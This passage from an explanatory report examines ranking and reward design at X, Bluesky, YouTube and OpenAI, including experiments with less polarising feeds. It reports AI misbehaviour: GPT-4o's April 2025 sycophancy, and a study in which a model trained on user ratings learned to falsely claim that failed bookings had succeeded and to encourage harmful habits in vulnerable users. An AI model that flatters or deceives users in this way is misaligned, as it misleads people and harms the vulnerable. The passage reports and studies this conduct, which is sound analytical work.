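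The August 2026 release supplied the missing ranking weights but not the live model. *What's missing*, an anonymous list of unpublished items, includes Phoenix's live model weights, the instructions given to the AI system that classifies posts, and several severity thresholds. X has published a small, two-layer version of Phoenix that anyone can run. It is useful for understanding the mechanism, but testing it for political slant would not establish the live model's slant.

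Outsiders also cannot confirm from the public files alone that X runs the code it publishes. In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review and to invite third parties to check that the live system matched it, as the Taiwanese site TechNews reported in *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Such a check would need access to the company's servers.

### Control over the new system

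People at X still set the objective, since they choose the ranking weights and can change them quickly. They can also act against particular kinds of post. Mick found that X had begun checking for labels on posts that fish for replies, and that labelled posts are meant to earn no points for predicted replies. The public code does not include the final switch that would put this into effect. X had also built, but not turned on, a 70 percent reduction for some posts from accounts the user does not follow. It would apply to posts with unusually many reposts or link clicks compared with likes, a pattern labelled "negativity" in the code.

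It is harder to predict what the model will do with these instructions. Leibniz-HBI, a German media research institute, argues in *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that preferences once visible in the code are now built into the model. According to the institute, right-wing populists attract a disproportionate share of reactions through insults and emotional content, and a model trained on reactions learns to promote them. Milli and colleagues' findings about anger make this plausible, but outsiders cannot test it without the live model. The change from 2023 is also one of degree, because the older ranking already relied on a neural network with unpublished weights.

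X's own staff can investigate much more. They could give the live model pairs of posts that differ only in their author or political message and compare the scores. They could also monitor the political mix of users' feeds. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2025 code could label posts as left, right or neutral and count how many of each a user received, though this logging was off by default. According to a comment in the code, the label was "used only for metrics tracking", and the auditors found no filter or score that depended on it. X therefore had the means to notice a political slant, whether or not it used them.

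X's new "Under the Hood" page lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month see whether X has attached labels to their posts or account, but it does not let them change the ranking weights. Users can still choose the chronological feed, and X can restore an earlier version of its ranking, but neither step removes the accounts that people followed because of the algorithm. To undo that effect, users would have to review the accounts they follow and decide which ones they still want.

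## Experiments that replaced engagement ranking with something else

A chronological feed is the simplest alternative to engagement ranking, but people use it less, and on Facebook in 2020 it showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources. If this were the only alternative, a company could fairly say it had to accept some extra hostility to keep its product usable. Researchers have since tested several feeds that are still personalised but rank posts by different criteria.

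### Changing a feed from outside

Academics usually cannot alter a platform's ranking without the company's help. Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* by using Bluesky, a social network similar to X that publishes a live stream of all public posts and lets outsiders build feeds for its users. They enrolled 2,000 active users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly assigned each to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the November 2024 US presidential election. About three-quarters completed the study.

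Two other experiments used browser extensions, which intercept the posts a platform sends to someone's computer and re-order them before they appear on the screen. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) did this on X, and *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* did it on X, Facebook and Reddit at once. Extensions let researchers compare a re-ordered feed with the one the company really runs, but they cannot re-order feeds on phones. The Bluesky researchers knew exactly how each of their feeds worked, but their engagement feed only imitated a commercial one.

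### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues built the engagement feed from the posts that had drawn the most engagement across Bluesky in the past day and week. Software converted each post's text into a list of numbers, so that similar posts had similar numbers, and picked the posts closest to those the participant had liked before. The design drew on Twitter's published ranking code.

The redesigned feed, which the researchers called "diversified extremity", used the same method but adjusted the scores of political posts. A political post lost points if a classifier judged it toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. It also lost points if its author had posted more than five times that day, which about 1 percent of accounts do. It gained points if the classifier judged it constructive. The third feed was chronological.

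These adjustments could be small. In a pilot, the researchers multiplied the logarithm of a post's likes by a factor that ran from 0.965 for a purely toxic post to 1.02 for a purely constructive one, so a toxic post with about 1,480 likes would tie with a constructive post with 1,000. Even with these small adjustments, toxic posts made up 2.8 percent of the top 250, compared with 4.3 percent when the researchers ranked by likes alone, a difference of only about four posts. On Bluesky as a whole, 2.9 percent of posts were toxic.

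In the main experiment, the engagement feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one, by roughly 37 percent before the election and nearly 80 percent after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives 57.3 percent for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80 percent may apply only to outrage.

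Posts from outside a participant's network were consistently more toxic than posts from inside it. At the peak, 15.8 percent of posts from outside the network were toxic, compared with 10 percent of those from inside. This suggests that much of the amplification came from what was popular across the whole site. A company might therefore reduce the amplification by giving less weight to site-wide popularity while still tailoring the feed to each user.

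The redesigned feed contained less toxic, outraged and political content than the engagement feed. Its scoring formula penalised toxic political posts directly, so Kellogg Insight's claim that the algorithm was designed only to turn down the loudest accounts, not to moderate content, is misleading. Before the study began, one of the paper's referees objected that a fall in such posts would show little more than that the ranking worked as designed. The increase under the engagement feed is more informative, because its designers had not programmed it to favour outrage.

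The redesign was supposed to promote constructive posts, but it showed slightly fewer of them than the engagement feed did. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. About a tenth of the posts classified as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed amplified. The most prolific accounts also wrote more constructive and more toxic posts on average, so a penalty on frequent posting removed some of both.

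### What Bluesky users came to believe

People on the engagement feed thought their network was more hostile to the other party than people on the chronological feed did, especially after the election. Each week, participants estimated how acceptable other users would find it if they posted toxic political content, on a scale from −50 to 50. Estimates on the engagement feed were about 5 points lower than on the chronological feed, and lower than the ratings users themselves gave. The researchers had expected the engagement feed to raise these estimates.

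Brady's explanation is that toxic posts often attract angry replies, which readers take as a sign of disapproval. (The university's announcement quotes Brady describing the opposite error, but the published figures agree with Kellogg Insight's account.) Before the election, estimates on the redesigned feed were 3.4 points higher than on the engagement feed, which made them more accurate. A similar difference after the election narrowly missed statistical significance.

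After the election, people on the redesigned feed also said they enjoyed Bluesky more than people on the engagement feed did. They logged in about as often, but everyone in the study had instructions to log in twice a day, so this is weak evidence that a company could switch feeds without losing users.

The feeds had no detectable effect on how extreme participants' opinions were on six issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. The estimated differences were mostly within one point on a 100-point scale. The engagement feed also did not make people significantly more likely to like, share or write hostile or emotional posts, but this result is much less precise because such behaviour was rare. For most kinds of content, the data rule out only falls of more than about 50 to 70 percent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 percent, so the experiment could have missed a 50 percent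 increase in this behaviour.

The sample was also too small for a reliable test of polarisation. A referee warned at the planning stage that comparable experiments had found effects of 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations, while this one could detect only effects of about 0.10 or larger. Brady and colleagues then dropped partisan animosity as a main outcome and measured people's beliefs about it instead.

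### Re-ordering the feeds people already use

Piccardi and colleagues used an AI-based extension to identify hostile political posts and change how prominently they appeared. This targeted polarisation directly, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the amount of polarising material only indirectly.

Even small changes in exposure to hostile posts affected people's feelings about the opposing party within days, according to Beckwith's summary of the study for the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The effect was equivalent to 2.1 points on a 0-to-100 "feeling thermometer", on which people rate how warmly they feel about each party. The ranking changed only the position of hostile posts, so the study gives stronger evidence about the effect of hostility than a comparison of two whole feeds can.

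*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* tested whether such effects last and whether they occur on other platforms. From September 2024 to February 2025, its extension altered the feeds of people in five groups, while a sixth group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings. The sample of 9,386 leaned Democratic. An expert panel chose three of the five alternative rankings from a public competition. The researchers added the other two, which were based on "bridging" posts that show qualities such as curiosity, compassion and reasoning.

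| Ranking | What it did | People | Change in polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible, politically varied outlets | 1,444 | −0.044 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Raised bridging posts and lowered insults, threats and outrage | 1,400 | −0.042 |
| Uprank Bridging | Raised bridging posts only | 1,312 | Lower, not significant |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | 1,391 | Lower, not significant |
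| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones both parties would probably value | 1,433 | Lower, not significant |
| All five together | | 6,980 | −0.027 |

The average effect of 0.027 standard deviations is very small. A person drawn at random from the treated groups would be less polarised than one drawn from the control group about 50.8 percent of the time. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between people's ratings of the two parties shrank by 1.5 points. American polarisation has risen by an average of 0.6 points a year over recent decades, so the change equals about two and a half years of that rise. Part of it came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not everyone would count as an improvement.

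The polarisation result is only modestly secure, because it was one of three significant changes among ten main outcomes. However, the researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five groups, and all five estimates were in the same direction. They found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. The differences between the five rankings are too uncertain to show which is best.

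### Ranking by survey answers

A company can also survey a sample of users about what they value, for example by asking whether a particular post was worth their time. Nobody would answer that about every post, so engineers train a model on the answers to predict what each user would say about the rest. They then add the prediction to the ranking score as another term.

In the earlier example, a holiday photograph scored 0.077 and a political taunt 0.103. Suppose the model predicts a 60 percent chance that the user would call the photograph worthwhile and a 30 percent chance for the taunt. The photograph moves ahead once the weight on this prediction exceeds about 0.09. With a smaller weight, the survey does not change their order. A company can therefore truthfully say it uses surveys while engagement still decides most of the ranking.

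Users' stated preferences are likely to differ from their clicks. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied the feeds of 715 American users in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* and described engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. But Milli and colleagues found on Twitter that ranking by stated preference can hide political opponents' posts.

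Facebook's own tests suggest that the loss of engagement depends on how strong the ranking change is and how long the company waits. Mildly demoting posts that users considered bad for the world left sessions steady, and adding quality terms to the ranking helped engagement only in the long run.

User satisfaction and lower polarisation can also conflict. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* included four survey questions about people's recent experiences on each platform. Answers became slightly worse on average, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of Add News (0.068) and Challenging Stereotypes (0.064). Both rankings inserted posts from accounts people had not chosen to follow. A company that selected rankings by user surveys alone would probably reject Add News, although it had the largest estimated effect on polarisation. The Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic ranking did not significantly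 worsen people's experience, which makes it more promising than Add News.

### Why feeds change more than attitudes

A large relative change in a feed can be small in absolute terms. In the Bluesky pilot, ranking by likes raised the share of toxic posts by about half, but only by 14 in every 1,000 posts. Add News made a bigger change by reserving up to 15 percent of the feed for news, though most of the feed stayed the same. The even split in the retraining model similarly reserved space for calm posts.

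People also bring existing beliefs to a feed. Before the election, Bluesky users on the chronological feed overestimated the share of toxic posts on the site by roughly 30 percentage points, although their own feed closely matched the site's real mix. They must have formed that impression elsewhere or from earlier use, and a few weeks with a different feed did little to correct it. Users on the engagement feed saw more toxic posts but overestimated the share by nearly 4 points less, so greater exposure does not always raise people's estimates.

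The browser experiments changed only part of what participants saw, because most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants with a calmer feed on a laptop could still open the ordinary one on a phone. The measured effects were therefore probably smaller than they would have been if the whole service had changed.

The researchers who ran the six-month trial expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect for other reasons as well. Less polarised users tend to share less polarising posts, and politicians and journalists might write differently if a ranking stopped rewarding attacks. But writers could learn to write hostile posts that a classifier rates as constructive.

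There is little sign that the effect grows with time. It was 2.1 points after ten days of treatment in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, and 1.5 points after several months in the longer trial. The rankings differed, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that a small change in the feed steadily adds up to a large change in attitudes. One-off attempts to reduce polarisation have had a larger average effect, 5.4 points, according to a review cited in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. But it is doubtful how long those effects last, whereas a ranking can stay in place indefinitely and reach every user.

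### Could a company afford it?

The five rankings together reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. The Facebook reduction comes to a little over two hours a year for each desktop user. Diverse Approval was the exception, with no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit use and a reduction in time on X.

The increase in time spent on X is the most important of these results for judging whether a company could have avoided the harm. Outsiders used a browser extension to make the feed less polarising, and people used it more, so X's own ranking evidently did not maximise even time spent. Time spent is an imperfect measure, though, because people may scroll for longer when they are finding less of what they want. The trial also did not measure advertising income.

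The researchers argue that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so their six-month trial probably captured the lasting effect. There is some reason to doubt this, because the result of Facebook's test of quality terms reversed at some point between one month and two years. The small losses on Facebook and Reddit could therefore shrink or grow after six months.

Some of the designs would also be easier to defend in public than others. A limit on accounts that post more than five times a day applies equally to every party. Add News requires somebody to decide which outlets are credible, and Facebook has faced accusations of political bias over such decisions. Any of these rankings would need software to classify huge numbers of posts, but large platforms already do this to find spam and abuse.

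Facebook could probably tolerate losing 22 seconds of use a day per desktop user. But if its managers refuse to accept any loss of use, as they did when demoting posts that users considered bad for the world, they will reject most of these designs, even if the loss is small.

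## The ChatGPT update of April 2025

Training a chatbot on users' reactions changes what it writes, whereas a social feed can only choose among posts that people have already written. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that the company began withdrawing it three days later. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which means that a model endorses what the user says or implies even when it is false or unwise. OpenAI published two accounts of the episode, and the New York Times later interviewed staff, so the public record covers the training, the tests and the decision to launch.

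### How approval becomes a reward

The longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains such a model. Engineers take a model already trained on a large body of text and train it further on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

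People cannot judge every reply, so developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict their judgements. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of training against such a model, in which

**new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)**

where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose a user states a false belief, the original model agrees with it 20 percent of the time, and every agreeing reply earns half a point more than every correction. After training with β at 2, the model agrees 40 percent of the time. With β at 4, it agrees 65 percent of the time. If the original model had agreed only 0.1 percent of the time, the stronger training would raise this to just 0.7 percent, so a model that is sure of its facts changes little.

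The bias changes with the user's views because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the reply. If raters like replies that match the belief in the question, the reward model can learn to score agreement highly. The chatbot will then support a tax rise when talking to a user who favours it and oppose it when talking to one who doesn't. Collecting prompts from both sides of an issue does not help, because the two political slants cancel out but the preference for agreement remains.

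The reward can favour correction even when raters prefer agreement in most comparisons, because strong preferences count for more than mild ones. In the standard model of such comparisons, the agreeing reply's reward minus the correction's equals the average log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If raters favour agreement by 60 to 40 in nine comparisons out of ten, but favour the correction by 99 to 1 in the tenth, the average is slightly negative, so the correction earns more.

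Shapira and colleagues also tested publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a mistaken belief, they generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 corrections and compared the scores. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. They then had a chatbot write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreeing replies had scored higher and fell on the others. Training on approval can therefore make a chatbot more truthful on most questions but less truthful on a large minority.

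They conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, since someone with a misconception will tend to prefer the reply that repeats it. They did not test this, but ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts. They also derive a correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of any reply that endorses a false belief. In the example above, a penalty of half a point would bring agreement back to 20 percent. The correction is hard to apply because developers would need software that reliably recognises agreement, including implied agreement.

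### Approval, preference and engagement

OpenAI used three kinds of user signal in April 2025. All three are engagement metrics in the broad sense, but they can favour different replies.

| Signal | What it records | Where OpenAI used it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on one reply | Training and A/B tests |
| Preference | Which of two replies a user chooses | A/B tests |
| Engagement in the narrow sense | How much people use the chatbot and whether they return | A/B tests |

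Someone may give a thumbs-up to a short, correct answer and leave at once, or spend an hour arguing with a chatbot that annoys them. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) measured how far such signals can diverge in an early experiment at Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with invented characters. A chatbot wrote several candidate replies, and a reward model chose among them. The researchers trained three reward models on different signals, tested each on a separate group of new users for 30 days, and compared the results with a chatbot that had no reward model.

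| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the third model's lead over the second may be due to chance. The first model produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Asking for a different reply is a mild form of disapproval, and avoiding such requests apparently kept more users than prolonging the chat did. In other tests, conversation length rose by up to 70 percent. Irvine and colleagues planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, which would deliberately create a feedback loop. They did not measure sycophancy or users' well-being.

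### From the new reward to the rollback

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding a new signal can make a model favour flattery even if the old signal is unchanged. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 1 point above a flattering reply, while user ratings score the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If ratings have 30 percent of the total weight, the correction still scores 0.25 points higher overall, but at 50 percent the flattering reply leads by the same amount. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.

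The best source on what happened next is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one version, later known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own account mentions only "usage patterns" among the metrics in such tests.

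OpenAI therefore used users' approval in training, and used their preferences and return visits to help choose the winning version, as in the ten-version model above. Neither OpenAI nor the Times reports that the company trained the model directly on return visits or time spent.

Before the launch, Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said that it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. Three employees told the Times that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy in hands-on testing, that some were more concerned about tone and style, and that others found the model "slightly off". Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the formal test results. The difference matters because the word "sycophancy"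 would have given managers a much clearer warning than a report that something felt wrong.

OpenAI launched the update, called HH, because of its good results with users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". It began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and when one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

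The restored version, known as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering, and according to the Times these included GG. The company kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the shorter of OpenAI's two accounts, described GG as having "more balanced behavior". GG was more balanced than HH, but the rollback undid only the latest update.

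It is unclear how much of the fault came from the thumbs-up reward. The Times reports that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. In its longer account, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and adds that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It has not published a comparison of the model with and without that reward. The episode is good evidence that training on user approval can skew a chatbot in a single round, but weaker evidence of a feedback loop that grows from round to round, although two flattering updates in a row are what such a loop would produce.

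### When only some users reward bad advice

HH flattered so many people that its fault was obvious within days. An earlier laboratory study suggests that training on feedback can also produce faults that are much harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, on ratings from users simulated by other language models.

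In one setting, a ticket-booking tool failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because admitting the error led to bad ratings. In another, users talked about problems such as drug use, and only 2 percent of them rewarded the model for encouraging a harmful habit. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

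The obvious remedies worked poorly. Mixing in standard safety data improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to change the harmful behaviour, even when that data made up three-quarters of the training material. When another AI model was used to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the trained model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking at all. Standard tests for sycophancy often detected no change after the harmful training, and they detected none when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable. A company that adds such a test may therefore still miss an update that flatters only a few users, even if the test would catch one that flatters everyone.

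Williams and colleagues simulated these users and wrote descriptions suggesting that the vulnerable ones were gullible, though they report that the result did not depend on this. Their study shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often real users' ratings would trigger it.

### How people respond to flattery

People reward flattery, at least in the short run. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from several companies and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. One user asked whether it was all right to hang rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply said visitors should take their rubbish home, whereas GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable", according to The Decoder. The study used a November 2024 version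 of GPT-4o, so the model was already sycophantic before the April update.

On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time. This result is weaker than it looks, because the models had to choose between two verdicts, according to the 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, and random guessing would also have favoured the writer about half the time. The comparison on general advice questions is better evidence, because the models endorsed far more of users' actions than the human advisers, who endorsed 39 percent.

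In the most realistic of three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was randomly set to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves 25 percent more in the right and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated its replies 9 percent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. In a separate experiment, telling people that the advice came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to its effect on their judgement.

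The experiment compared the agreeable chatbot with one that took the opposite side, and it included no neutral version. Part of the gap may therefore reflect people's dislike of criticism rather than the appeal of flattery. People's stated intentions after one conversation also do not show that they would come back. The employees' account of HH is more direct evidence about actual return visits, but it comes without published figures.

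### Bias that passes between people and AI

People and AI can also reinforce each other's errors without ratings. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed people groups of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the faces were more sad or more happy overall. Exactly half of the groups were more sad. Glickman and Sharot then trained an AI model on the answers and had new participants do the task alongside it.

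| Who judged | Groups judged "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First 50 people | 53% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65% |
| New people, before working with the AI | 50% |
| New people, last block of trials with the AI | 61% |

The new people answered before seeing the AI's answer to the same faces, so they had learned the bias and were not just copying. When the researchers replaced the AI with people, the bias did not grow. Participants changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the AI but only 11 percent of disagreements with another person.

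The AI amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on correct answers with a 3-point bias added, its bias was also 3 points. When they trained it on random answers with the same bias, it judged every group to be sad, because always giving the more common answer predicted the random answers best. User ratings are also noisy, so a slight but consistent preference for flattery could have a disproportionate effect on a chatbot.

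The same process can improve people's judgement. In a different task, people estimated how many dots on a screen moved to the right, and an accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People underestimated how much a biased algorithm had influenced them. These experiments cover only one cycle of the feedback loop, because nobody retrained the AI on the second group's answers. Also, none of the systems was designed to please its users.

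Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in a position paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, that safety tests of single replies can miss harm that builds up over months, just as checks on single posts can miss the effect of a whole feed. A chatbot may also have a tighter feedback loop than a feed because it writes new text for each user, draws inferences from what the user confides, may remember earlier sessions, and often advises the same person on work, health and relationships. An assistant with memory can therefore adapt to a user's views even if nobody retrains the model.

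Li and colleagues present this as a hypothesis, and the evidence they cite is mixed. In a three-week study, repeated use of a sycophantic AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with their real-world social interactions. A four-week trial found that the kind of chatbot or conversation people were assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers did not control the amount of use, so loneliness or distress may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it.

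### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to block releases over behaviour problems, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early. In its shorter account, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, but HH also did better on return visits, so a longer-term measure will not necessarily penalise flattery.

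In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, pushed back against delusional thinking. A psychiatrist whose Stanford laboratory helped test it said it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users found it cold, and OpenAI later let people choose among personalities, including a "friendly" one. In an October announcement, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The announcement linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. A spokeswoman said OpenAI pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

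Evidence on newer models is limited. Stanford researchers retested known weaknesses of language models and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after the first paper to describe them. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, on the Russian site TechInsider, that agreement with the user was one of three weaknesses that had grown. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes users who complain that ChatGPT flatters them as much as ever, though the journalist's own five tests suggested otherwise. Those informal tests are much weaker evidence than a systematic comparison, so sycophancy probably remains a common fault.

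### Who could have stopped the launch

OpenAI's managers could have withheld HH, and the company says they considered it. Turley oversaw the update, but the published accounts do not name who made the final decision. The Model Behavior team could object but evidently could not block the release, because the company did not yet treat a model's personality as a reason to stop a release.

The managers knew about the risk. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed it in connection with GPT-4o "for a while". A researcher had described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. In March 2025, Altman had forwarded to colleagues some puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. Gretchen Krueger, a former policy researcher at OpenAI,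 said that people had foreseen some of the harm from training chatbots to keep users coming back.

The managers had favourable numbers from users and an unfavourable impression from experts, but no sycophancy score to weigh against the numbers. This makes the mistake easier to understand, although the company had chosen what to measure. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* contrasts the missing test with OpenAI's public promise of "rigorous measurement". Waiting for a test would also have done little harm, since users would have kept GG in the meantime.

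Another warning had come from a month-long study of 981 people, published by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in March 2025. The heaviest users had the worst outcomes. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. OpenAI shelved the suggestion for months.

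Users could not have prevented the launch, because OpenAI did not announce the update in advance and a person who pressed thumbs-up on a kind reply could not have known how it would affect the answers other people got. Once HH was public, their complaints led OpenAI to withdraw it within days. Users did not resist GG's milder flattery as strongly, and it stayed in use for months. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases do not establish that flattery caused the crises. But HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain conversations that lasted weeks or months, and any investigation of the chatbot's part in those cases would have to look at the versions OpenAI kept.

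## YouTube's use of AI agents to design and test its recommendations

OpenAI's staff built the candidate versions of GPT-4o and chose which one to launch. At YouTube, AI agents now write some of the changes to the recommendation system, run live tests of them and collect the results. Some of these changes alter the reward, the score that defines a good recommendation during training. For most of YouTube's history, people set that score and changed it slowly.

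### From clicks to satisfaction surveys

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), by Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, describes how the system's objectives changed. At first, YouTube showed everyone the same page of popular videos. It began building personalised recommendations in 2008 and treated clicks as a sign of satisfaction. By 2011, staff had realised that people could click on a video and be disappointed. Someone looking for Wimbledon highlights, for example, might open a video of a fan discussing the match in a bedroom. YouTube added watch time as a signal in 2012, and views immediately fell by 20 percent.

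People can also regret what they watch. YouTube therefore asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and counted viewing as "valued watchtime" only if the video got four or five stars. A model predicts the ratings that viewers don't give. YouTube's current help page still lists these surveys as a signal, along with watch history, searches, likes and dislikes.

Some people are very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, so a system that measured satisfaction perfectly could still promote them. YouTube deals with such material separately, using software trained on human evaluators' judgements to recognise "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. It began demoting these videos in 2019. In the United States, watch time from recommendations of borderline videos to non-subscribers fell by 70 percent. An earlier demotion of tabloid-style videos raised watch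 time by 0.5 percent over two and a half months.

Goodrow was defending the company, and YouTube did not include the data behind these figures. Guillaume Chaslot, who had worked on YouTube's algorithm, gave a less flattering account in evidence to the British Parliament, transcribed in the Joint Committee on the Draft Online Safety Bill's *Consideration of government's draft Online Safety Bill* (2021). He said people inside the companies had told him that the companies did not look for harms proactively and acted only under public pressure. But in both accounts, people had to notice a fault in the objective and decide how to correct it.

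### Two agents and a journal

*Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, written by engineers at Google, describes two agents that run on the company's Gemini language models. The agents work on the model that ranks videos on YouTube's watch page and on a second part of the site. They share a journal of past experiments.

The offline agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, train models that include them, and score the results on stored data. It can change the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training), the architecture (the structure of the neural network) or the reward. It compares new optimisers and architectures by their prediction error. This would not work for rewards, because a model that predicts only clicks has an easier task, and so a smaller error, than one that predicts both clicks and satisfaction. For the reward, the agent searches user logs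 for patterns, such as whether videos that people share are also watched for longer. It then scores each new reward by a separate measure, such as how well the resulting model's predictions match long watches.

The online agent runs once a day. It ranks the candidates in the journal, trains the best few, tests them on live traffic and records their effect on the company's main business metrics. When a candidate drops out of the top group, the agent stops testing it. Engineers supply the first research idea and review the final metrics.

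The paper reports roughly 1 to 10 experiments a week under the old workflow and about 100 with the agents. These figures are orders of magnitude and do not separate offline trials from live tests. Engineers used to spend hours on each experiment, and the paper puts that time at zero with the agents. The language models cost about $20,000 over six months.

### What it means to redefine the reward

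A ranking model learns from past recommendations, each scored using a formula called the reward, which calculates the score from what the user did. Changing the formula therefore changes which videos the model learns to favour, even if users behave as before.

YouTube's old formula had the form (A + B) × C, with the meaning of the terms withheld. The agent added a factor, N, that indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site:

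**New reward = N × (A + B) × C**

Suppose the old reward was the number of minutes watched, and N is 1 for an attentive viewer and 0.5 for one who seems to have stopped watching.

| Video | Minutes watched | N | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
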